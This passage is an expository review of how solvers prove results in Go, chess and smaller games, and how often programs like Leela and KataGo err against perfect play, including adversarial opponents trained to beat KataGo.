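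One position shows how many extra searches a poor prior can cause. The original network gave 41.6 percent to one White move and 13.3 percent to another that was easier to prove. The solver with the fixed network needed 1.63 billion searches for the whole position, including 1.48 billion on the first move. With continuous training, the solver soon switched to the second move and needed only 136 million searches in total.

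Both solvers started with the same network, so the comparison measures only the benefit of training it further. Wu and colleagues left out some openings that neither solver could finish within a day, so the savings may not hold for the full game.

Recognising safe positions earlier can help even more than better priors. In a seki, each player has stones that the other cannot capture without losing their own, so White survives and wins at Killall-Go. A solver that cannot recognise a seki has to keep searching long after the result is settled. *Solving 7x7 Killall-Go with Seki Database* (Tsai, Wei et al., 2024) presents a precomputed table of 254,342 such patterns. With the table, the solver took 482 seconds to finish an opening that it had failed to finish in a day without it. That opening was chosen because it was likely to lead to seki, and on two common openings the table saved only 10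 to 18 percent of the time.

### Relevance zones

Solvers for Go also use relevance zones to skip the opponent's moves that provably do not matter. A relevance zone is a set of points on which a winning strategy depends, so changing the stones anywhere else leaves the position a win.

Suppose Black plays far from a White group and White answers with a move that makes the group safe. The solver marks the points needed for that safety. White's answer also works against every other Black move outside those points, so the solver can skip those moves. It then searches Black's moves inside the zone and combines the zones from White's refutations into one zone for the original position. If Black has 300 legal moves and only 12 are inside the first zone, the solver has to search at most 13 of them.

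The resulting search is as selective as a strong policy, but it produces a valid proof because the zone excludes only moves that cannot matter. A low prior means only that a move probably does not matter.

*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go* (Shih, Wu and colleagues, 2025) covers 106 problems from a well-known Go book, where the task is to save a group on a full 19 by 19 board. An older method solved 11. Using relevance zones and a network trained to make groups safe in fewer moves raised this to 68. Storing each zone as a pattern the solver could reuse elsewhere raised it to 83, with five minutes per problem.

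In two problems, the solvers found a different move from the one the book gave as the only answer. One was a valid alternative that the book had missed. The book had rejected the other because it saves the group with less territory, but the solver counted only survival, and a proof certifies a move only for the goal the program was given.

A position can have several valid zones, and a smaller one lets the solver skip more moves and matches more positions. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Relevance-Zone Reduction in Game Solving*, solved positions repeatedly, each time forbidding the proof from depending on another point. Over 10,000 Killall-Go positions, this shrank the average zone from 26.5 points to 22.8, a reduction of about 14 percent. They did not measure how much time the smaller zones would save in a full proof.

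### Where chess and Go stand

Nobody has proved whether chess is a win or a draw from the starting position. Tablebases cover endings with up to seven of the game's 32 pieces, and researchers have explored only some endings with eight. The checkers databases covered positions with up to 10 of that game's 24 pieces.

The checkers and Othello proofs allow a crude estimate of the search needed to solve chess. In both, the number of positions searched was close to N^(2/3), where N is the number of possible positions. For chess, with 4.8 × 10^44 possible positions, this gives about 6 × 10^29 positions to search, roughly 400 billion times as many as for Othello. Two games are too few to establish a rule, and minichess shows that chess-like games can have unexpectedly short proofs. Takizawa thinks chess may be the next major game to be weakly solved, but says this might require theoretical breakthroughs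 as well as faster computers.

The largest Go boards solved by computer have 30 intersections. Kharma and Schintke showed in October 2026 that, with perfect play, Black wins by 4 points on a 5 by 6 board and by 8 on a 3 by 10 board. They also found that the repetition rule can change the result. On a 4 by 7 board, Black wins all 28 points under the simpler rule used in earlier proofs, but by only 12 if no earlier position may recur.

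The solver uses a small learned formula with 14 inputs to estimate who is winning and decide what to search first. This guidance reduced the work by a factor of 4.7. A theorem about when a stored proof remains valid after a different sequence of moves saved far more. Without it, the solver needed almost 6,000 times as much work on the 3 by 7 board. The learned formula affects only the order of the search, so errors in it cannot make a result wrong.

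The work needed to solve Go grows about tenfold for every two or three points added to the board. Kharma and Schintke estimate that 6 by 6 Go would take at least 10^14 steps, or about 50 days on their 192-thread machine. They describe it as out of reach without a qualitative advance, but that seems pessimistic if the true figure is close to their minimum. Full-size Go has 361 points, and at the same growth rate a proof would take between 10^122 and 10^178 steps.

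## How often these programs err where perfect play is known

Game results alone show that strong programs make mistakes, because perfect play from a given position always leads to the same result. Haque, Husna and colleagues point out in the talk *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* that both Black and White win games when AlphaZero-type programs play themselves. In the 2017 match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, White won 25 of the 100 games, Black won 3, and 72 ended in draws. If perfect play from the starting position leads to a draw, 28 of these games had the wrong result. The number is 75 if White can force a win and 97 if Black can. At least 28 games therefore contained a move that changed the value of the position.

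To find out which moves are wrong, researchers need positions whose result under perfect play is known, such as chess endings in a tablebase or Go endgames that an exact solver can handle. They let the program choose a move in each position and count an error if the move turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. A move that still wins but takes longer than necessary is not an error. DeepMind never released AlphaZero, so these tests use Leela for chess and KataGo for Go, which are open-source programs that use the same method.

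### Leela Chess Zero in endings with three to five pieces

Haque, Wei and Müller (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested version 0.27 of Leela with two networks from the same training run. The strong network was the run's best up to May 2021, and the weak one had received 60 updates from a random start. They tested both on every legal position in nine types of ending with three or four pieces, including the kings. They counted mirror images once and left out positions where every move leads to the same result.

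In queen against rook, the strong network's policy erred in 4,011 of 1,579,833 positions, or one in 394. With 400 simulations per move, Leela erred in 46, or one in about 34,000. Haque (2021), in a master's thesis also called *On the Road to Perfection?*, gives the counts for longer searches:

| Ending (each side also has a king) | Positions | Policy alone | 400 simulations | 800 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
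| Queen against queen | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 36 | 24 | 6 |
| Queen against rook | 1,579,833 | 4,011 | 46 | 18 | 1 |
| Rook against rook | 2,429,734 | 252 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pawn against pawn | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 423 | 129 | 52 |
| Pawn against queen | 4,320,585 | 6,132 | 13 | 5 | 4 |
| Pawn against rook | 5,514,997 | 13,227 | 196 | 73 | 26 |

Across all six endings, the error rate falls from 0.23 percent for the policy to 0.0035 percent with 400 simulations and 0.0004 percent with 1,600. In the three-piece endings, the policy made only five errors in 54,031 positions, and 400 simulations removed them all. The conference paper also gives separate error rates for wins and draws. Its rate for winning positions in pawn against rook is 0.41 percent after 400 simulations, which would mean thousands of errors instead of the 196 counted, so the counts are safer to use.

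Training made about as much difference as search. In queen against rook, the weak network with 400 simulations made 3,750 errors, nearly as many as the strong network's policy without search.

The policy erred most often at distances from mate that few positions share, even when the mate was close. This would make sense if such positions were rare in Leela's training games, but the researchers did not examine those games. Search removed the errors at short distances. In queen against rook, a small search left no errors in positions fewer than 35 plies from mate, according to the talk by Haque and colleagues.

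Errors were much more common with five pieces. Haque tested a random 1 percent of the positions with queen and rook against queen, an ending she chose because it is difficult. The policy erred in 1.86 percent of the 830,716 test positions, while Leela erred in 0.086 percent with 400 simulations and 0.028 percent with 1,600. With 400 simulations, its error rate was about 25 times as high as in the four-piece endings. The policy lost 5.2 percent of the drawn positions but failed to win only 1.1 percent of the winning ones.

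These searches were short. At the speed of its 2017 match, AlphaZero would have finished 1,600 simulations in a fiftieth of a second.

Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, compared Leela 0.29.0 with Stockfish 15.1. Without search, Stockfish erred in 1.47 percent of winning positions and Leela in 1.32 percent. In drawn positions, the rates were 1.67 percent for Stockfish and 1.07 percent for Leela. Leela did better in most of the four-piece endings and Stockfish in most of the five-piece ones. Searching 400 positions per move greatly reduced both programs' errors in the four test sets where the researchers tried it, and Leela still made fewer.

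These results reveal little about the programs at full strength, because the researchers set both to a rating of 2,850, far below Stockfish's best, and kept the searches very short. Leela's policy erred in about 1 percent of the queen-against-rook positions, four times the rate in the 2021 test, although the program was newer. The two tests selected their positions differently and probably used different networks, so each error rate applies only to the network and positions tested.

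### Errors of the policy, errors of the value and too few simulations

A wrong move can come from the policy, the value estimates, or a search that stopped too early. To separate these causes, Haque and her colleagues recorded the priors and values of the competing moves in several positions and let the search run past its usual limit.

In one position, each side has a king and a queen. Black can give check with the queen on g1, which wins, or on a1, which only draws. The policy gives a1 a prior of 10.7 percent and g1 9.7 percent, so the policy alone plays the wrong check. The value estimates favor g1, at +0.35 compared with +0.01 for a1. At equal visit counts, the higher prior makes the exploration bonus for a1 only 9 percent larger, far too little to offset the 0.34 gap in value. After a few simulations, g1 has the best mean value, and nearly all further visits go to it.

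The opposite happens in an ending with one pawn each. White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, and Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7. Advancing the pawn to d4 wins, while moving the king to b3 only draws. The policy gives the pawn move a slightly higher probability, 35.6 percent against 34.8 percent for the king move. But the network values the position at +0.11 after the pawn move and +0.15 after the king move, when the true values are +1 and 0. With 400, 800 or 1,600 simulations, Leela plays the king move.

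The winning idea becomes visible only after 15 plies. Both pawns race to promote, and White's new queen then gives three checks. The third attacks the black king along the first rank with Black's new queen behind it, so the king must move and White takes the queen. The network rates the early positions in this race as nearly drawn but gives the position after the third check a value above 0.99.

The search reaches such positions after about 2,200 simulations, and the pawn move's mean value jumps. Its visit count takes a little longer to catch up, and Leela plays the right move from about 2,700 simulations onwards.

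Two other cases took longer:

| Ending | Policy's first choice | Value estimates | When the search finds a winning move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queen against queen | Wrong | Right | After a few simulations |
| Pawn against pawn | Right | Wrong until deep in the line | After about 2,700 |
| Pawn against rook | Wrong | Wrong | After about 12,000 |
| Queen and rook against queen | Right | Right at first, then misleading | Up to 36, then again after 80,187 |

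In the last case, both the policy and the first value estimate favour a winning rook move, and Leela would have played it if the search had stopped after ten simulations. After 36 simulations, the mean value of a drawing king move overtakes the rook move's, because the network misjudges the positions that follow. Leela then prefers drawing moves until it has run more than 80,000 simulations.

Leela eventually found a winning move in all four positions, so the three slower cases could also be attributed to too few simulations. But the number of simulations a search needs depends on the errors it has to correct. If the network's values were exact, one visit to each move would be enough in every position. An error in the policy takes few simulations to correct when the right move still has a prior of around 10 percent, because the search first visits that move early. An error in the value takes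 more, because the search has to go deep enough to reach positions that the network evaluates correctly.

Even a long search can miss a forced mate. *Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) describes a position from a game between Leela and Stockfish 12 in which White can force mate in five moves, starting with a rook move to c2. A slightly later network from the same training run gave this move a prior of 16.5 percent, against 35.9 percent for a rook check on a5, and valued the two almost equally, at 0.27 and 0.29. Leela had not found the mate after searching more than a million positions, although Zhou and Riis say that a conventional alpha-beta search would typically find it almost at once.

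Zhou and Riis blame the policy for failing to guide the search. The first move's prior cannot fully explain the failure, because a move with a prior of 16.5 percent gets visits almost immediately. The problem must lie deeper in the search tree, where a low prior on a quiet move, or a misleading value, could keep the search from finding the rest of the mate.

### KataGo in Go endgames

Go has no tablebases for the full board, so Husna and Müller tested KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, on endgames that an exact solver can split into independent areas. They used version 1.12.4 with an 18-block network from 2023. They presented the tests at a conference in 2024 and published them in 2025.

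The hardest test set was 22 problems from a book on the mathematics of Go endgames, *Mathematical Go* by Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe. White is to move in each and can win by half a point, so a single lost point loses the game. A second set contains the same problems with the areas walled off more clearly, which lets the solver handle them. The other two sets come from perfect games that the solver played from some of these problems, and from simplified versions of problem C.11. The table shows the share of positions in which KataGo's move kept the best result, averaged over five runs:

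| Positions | Number | Policy alone | 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified problems | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Perfect games | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Parts of C.11 | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The problems are harder partly because they have only one or two winning moves, while many positions in the other sets have four to ten. The solver's games also become simpler as they go on, because fewer points remain in dispute.

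Husna and Müller then doubled the search ten times, from 100 visits to 102,400. The success rate on the problems rose steadily with a small, weak network but reached only about 60 percent, while with the strong network it rose at first and then fell. Each problem makes up 4.5 percent of its set, so one or two changed answers are enough to move the curve. Husna and Müller suspect that in several endgames KataGo picks a correct move largely by chance, even after a long search.

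Problem C.3 shows why more search may not help. The policy gives the only winning move, K1, a prior of 10 percent, and gives three losing moves 35, 17 and 11 percent. The search switches between these three losing moves as it grows, and after 25,600 visits almost all further visits go to one of them, F11. KataGo never chose K1, even with more than 200,000 visits.

The main error is in KataGo's value estimates. White can force a win, but KataGo estimated White's chance of winning at less than 40 percent after every move, including K1. When the estimates for winning and losing moves are so similar, small errors determine which move the search selects. A lack of visits does not explain the mistake, because K1's prior of 10 percent is enough for the search to visit it many times.

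KataGo makes the opposite error in the modified version of C.11, where it rates the losing moves about as highly as the winning ones. After 1,600 visits it chose P9, a winning move, but when it searched deeper, its estimate of P9 fell and it switched to a losing move.

KataGo played 120 full games against the solver, each starting from a position in the perfect games with KataGo on the winning side, and won 109. The paper lists KataGo's search as 500 visits per move, while the slides of the later talk list 100. An ordinary Go program might never have exploited the moves that lost KataGo the other 11 games.

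### Connect Four, Chomp and Nim

In a small game, a solver can check every move. Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained small AlphaZero-type programs and compared their moves with exact solutions. In 60 complete games of Connect Four, the program agreed with the solver on 78.5 percent of the moves, and every game included at least one move on which they disagreed. The program agreed with the solver in 59 percent of 56 positions reached by random moves.

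These figures overstate the errors because the solver counts only the fastest win or the slowest loss as correct, so some mismatches did not change the result. The program also trained on only about 14,000 games, compared with 44 million for AlphaZero at chess.

Chomp gives a stricter test, because every missed winning move turns a win into a loss. Players take turns choosing a square on a rectangular board and removing it, along with all the squares below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the top-left corner loses. On a square board, the first player can win by leaving only the top row and the left column, then copying the opponent's moves on the other arm. In the sample games on 9-by-9 and 10-by-10 boards, the program followed this plan perfectly. On a 10-by-11 board, where the arms have different lengths, it kept the win in only 47.4 percent of the winning positions.

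When Kong and colleagues added the solver's best moves to the training targets, the program made no errors in 60 games on the 10 by 11 board. A network of this size could therefore learn the right moves for those games, although it had not learned them through ordinary self-play. But in random positions on the same board, the improved program was right only 83 percent of the time.

The Connect Four games also show how self-play can train the network on wrong values. In 14.4 percent of the positions that were lost with perfect play, the losing side went on to win because the opponent also erred. Training would label these positions as wins.

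Zhou and Riis trained similar programs to play Nim and found that they could handle fewer than ten piles. The binary rule for perfect play is easy to calculate but hard for a network to learn. Changing a single pile can reverse the result, so a player who knows all the piles but one cannot tell who is winning. In chess and Go, seeing part of the board usually gives some indication of who is ahead. On large Nim boards, the network's policy and value were both no better than guessing, and search could help only near the end of the game.

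### Opponents trained to beat KataGo

Researchers can also find KataGo's errors by training an opponent to provoke them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) did this with KataGo's strongest network from June 2022 in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Their program learned by playing against a frozen copy of KataGo, and used KataGo's own network to predict the copy's replies. The training took about 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo.

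The first opponent won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, but it won on a technicality, by getting KataGo to pass too early under the computer rules for scoring. To block this, the researchers forbade KataGo to pass while the result could still change, and they trained a new opponent.

The new opponent won by a different method, now known as the cyclic attack. It lets KataGo build a ring of connected stones around a small group, then surrounds and captures the whole ring. A human player could easily avoid this by capturing the small group first. The attacking program otherwise plays so badly that it loses to amateurs.

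KataGo's value estimate is badly wrong in these games. It typically gives KataGo more than a 99 percent chance of winning for most of the game, and often drops sharply only one move before the capture. Increasing KataGo's search from 4,096 visits per move to 10 million lowered the opponent's win rate only from 97 to 72 percent, and the larger search would take over an hour per move on a fast home computer.

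One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the opponent's games and learned to carry out its attack without a computer. He won more than 90 percent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the training games from positions that contain such rings. Newer networks soon learned to beat the original opponent. Wang and colleagues trained it further, and it started winning again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, repeated the attack on two later networks:

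| KataGo network | Extra training against the attack | KataGo's visits per move | Opponent's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | None | No search | 100% |
| June 2022 | None | 4,096 | 97% |
| June 2022 | None | 1 million | 82% |
| June 2022 | None | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | 5 months | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 1 year | 65,536 | 27% |
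| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | 1.4 years | 65,536 | 56% |

The opponent differs from one network to the next, so the rise since 2023 does not show that KataGo became easier to beat. Some samples are also small, with 50 games at each of the two largest budgets and 40 at 100,000 visits.

The December 2023 network had another weakness. One opponent set up positions in which KataGo gave away two stones for nothing and could not recapture because of the rule against repeating a position. This attack won 91 percent of games when KataGo used 512 visits per move, but it was much less effective when KataGo searched longer.

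Tseng and colleagues tried two further defences. In the first, they alternated between training an opponent and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. The final KataGo network beat nearly all the opponents it had trained against, but a new opponent trained to exploit it won 59 percent of games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits and 42 percent at 65,536. A longer search was more effective against another new opponent, which was less heavily trained, with under 5 percent of the computation used to train the network. That opponent won 81 percent of games at 512 visits but only 4 percent at 4,096.

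The second defence used a transformer instead of a convolutional network. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks, which build up information about the board from small neighbourhoods, might evaluate large rings poorly. Tseng and colleagues trained the transformer from scratch by self-play, but the attack still won 78 percent of games against it at 65,536 visits. They now consider self-play a likely cause of the vulnerability, because both sides of a training game have the same weaknesses.

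### What these tests say about ordinary play

The tablebase tests count every legal arrangement of the pieces equally, including many that would not arise in sensible play. They also leave out positions where every move has the same value and an error is impossible, so Leela's error rate over all moves in these endings would be lower. In practice, Leela can avoid the errors by looking up these endings in a tablebase. However, the tests cover only the simplest part of chess. The error rate rose sharply from four pieces to five, but one deliberately difficult ending is too little evidence to estimate the rate with twenty or thirty pieces.

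The Go problems came from a book of difficult positions, and each has a margin of half a point. In an ordinary game, KataGo may be many points ahead by the endgame, so a one-point slip would not change the result. Positions like C.3 therefore show that long searches can fail, but not how often they fail in ordinary games.

The rings are even rarer in ordinary play. KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals and amateurs used it for study, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them. The high win rates measure how often a trained opponent can cause an error, not how often KataGo makes one against an opponent trying to play well.

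Zhou and Riis distinguish a champion, which always gets the best possible result from the normal starting position, from an expert, which finds a best move in every position. A program could be a champion without being an expert if it always steered the game into positions it plays correctly. Leela's endgame errors show only that it is not an expert. The attacks on KataGo show that it is not even a champion, because those games start from an empty board and KataGo loses from positions that an amateur could have won.

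A network can become harder to exploit but weaker in ordinary play. Tseng and colleagues hardened a June 2022 network against attack over nine rounds. The resulting network was more difficult to exploit, but the original won 66 percent of direct games between the two at 4,096 visits each.
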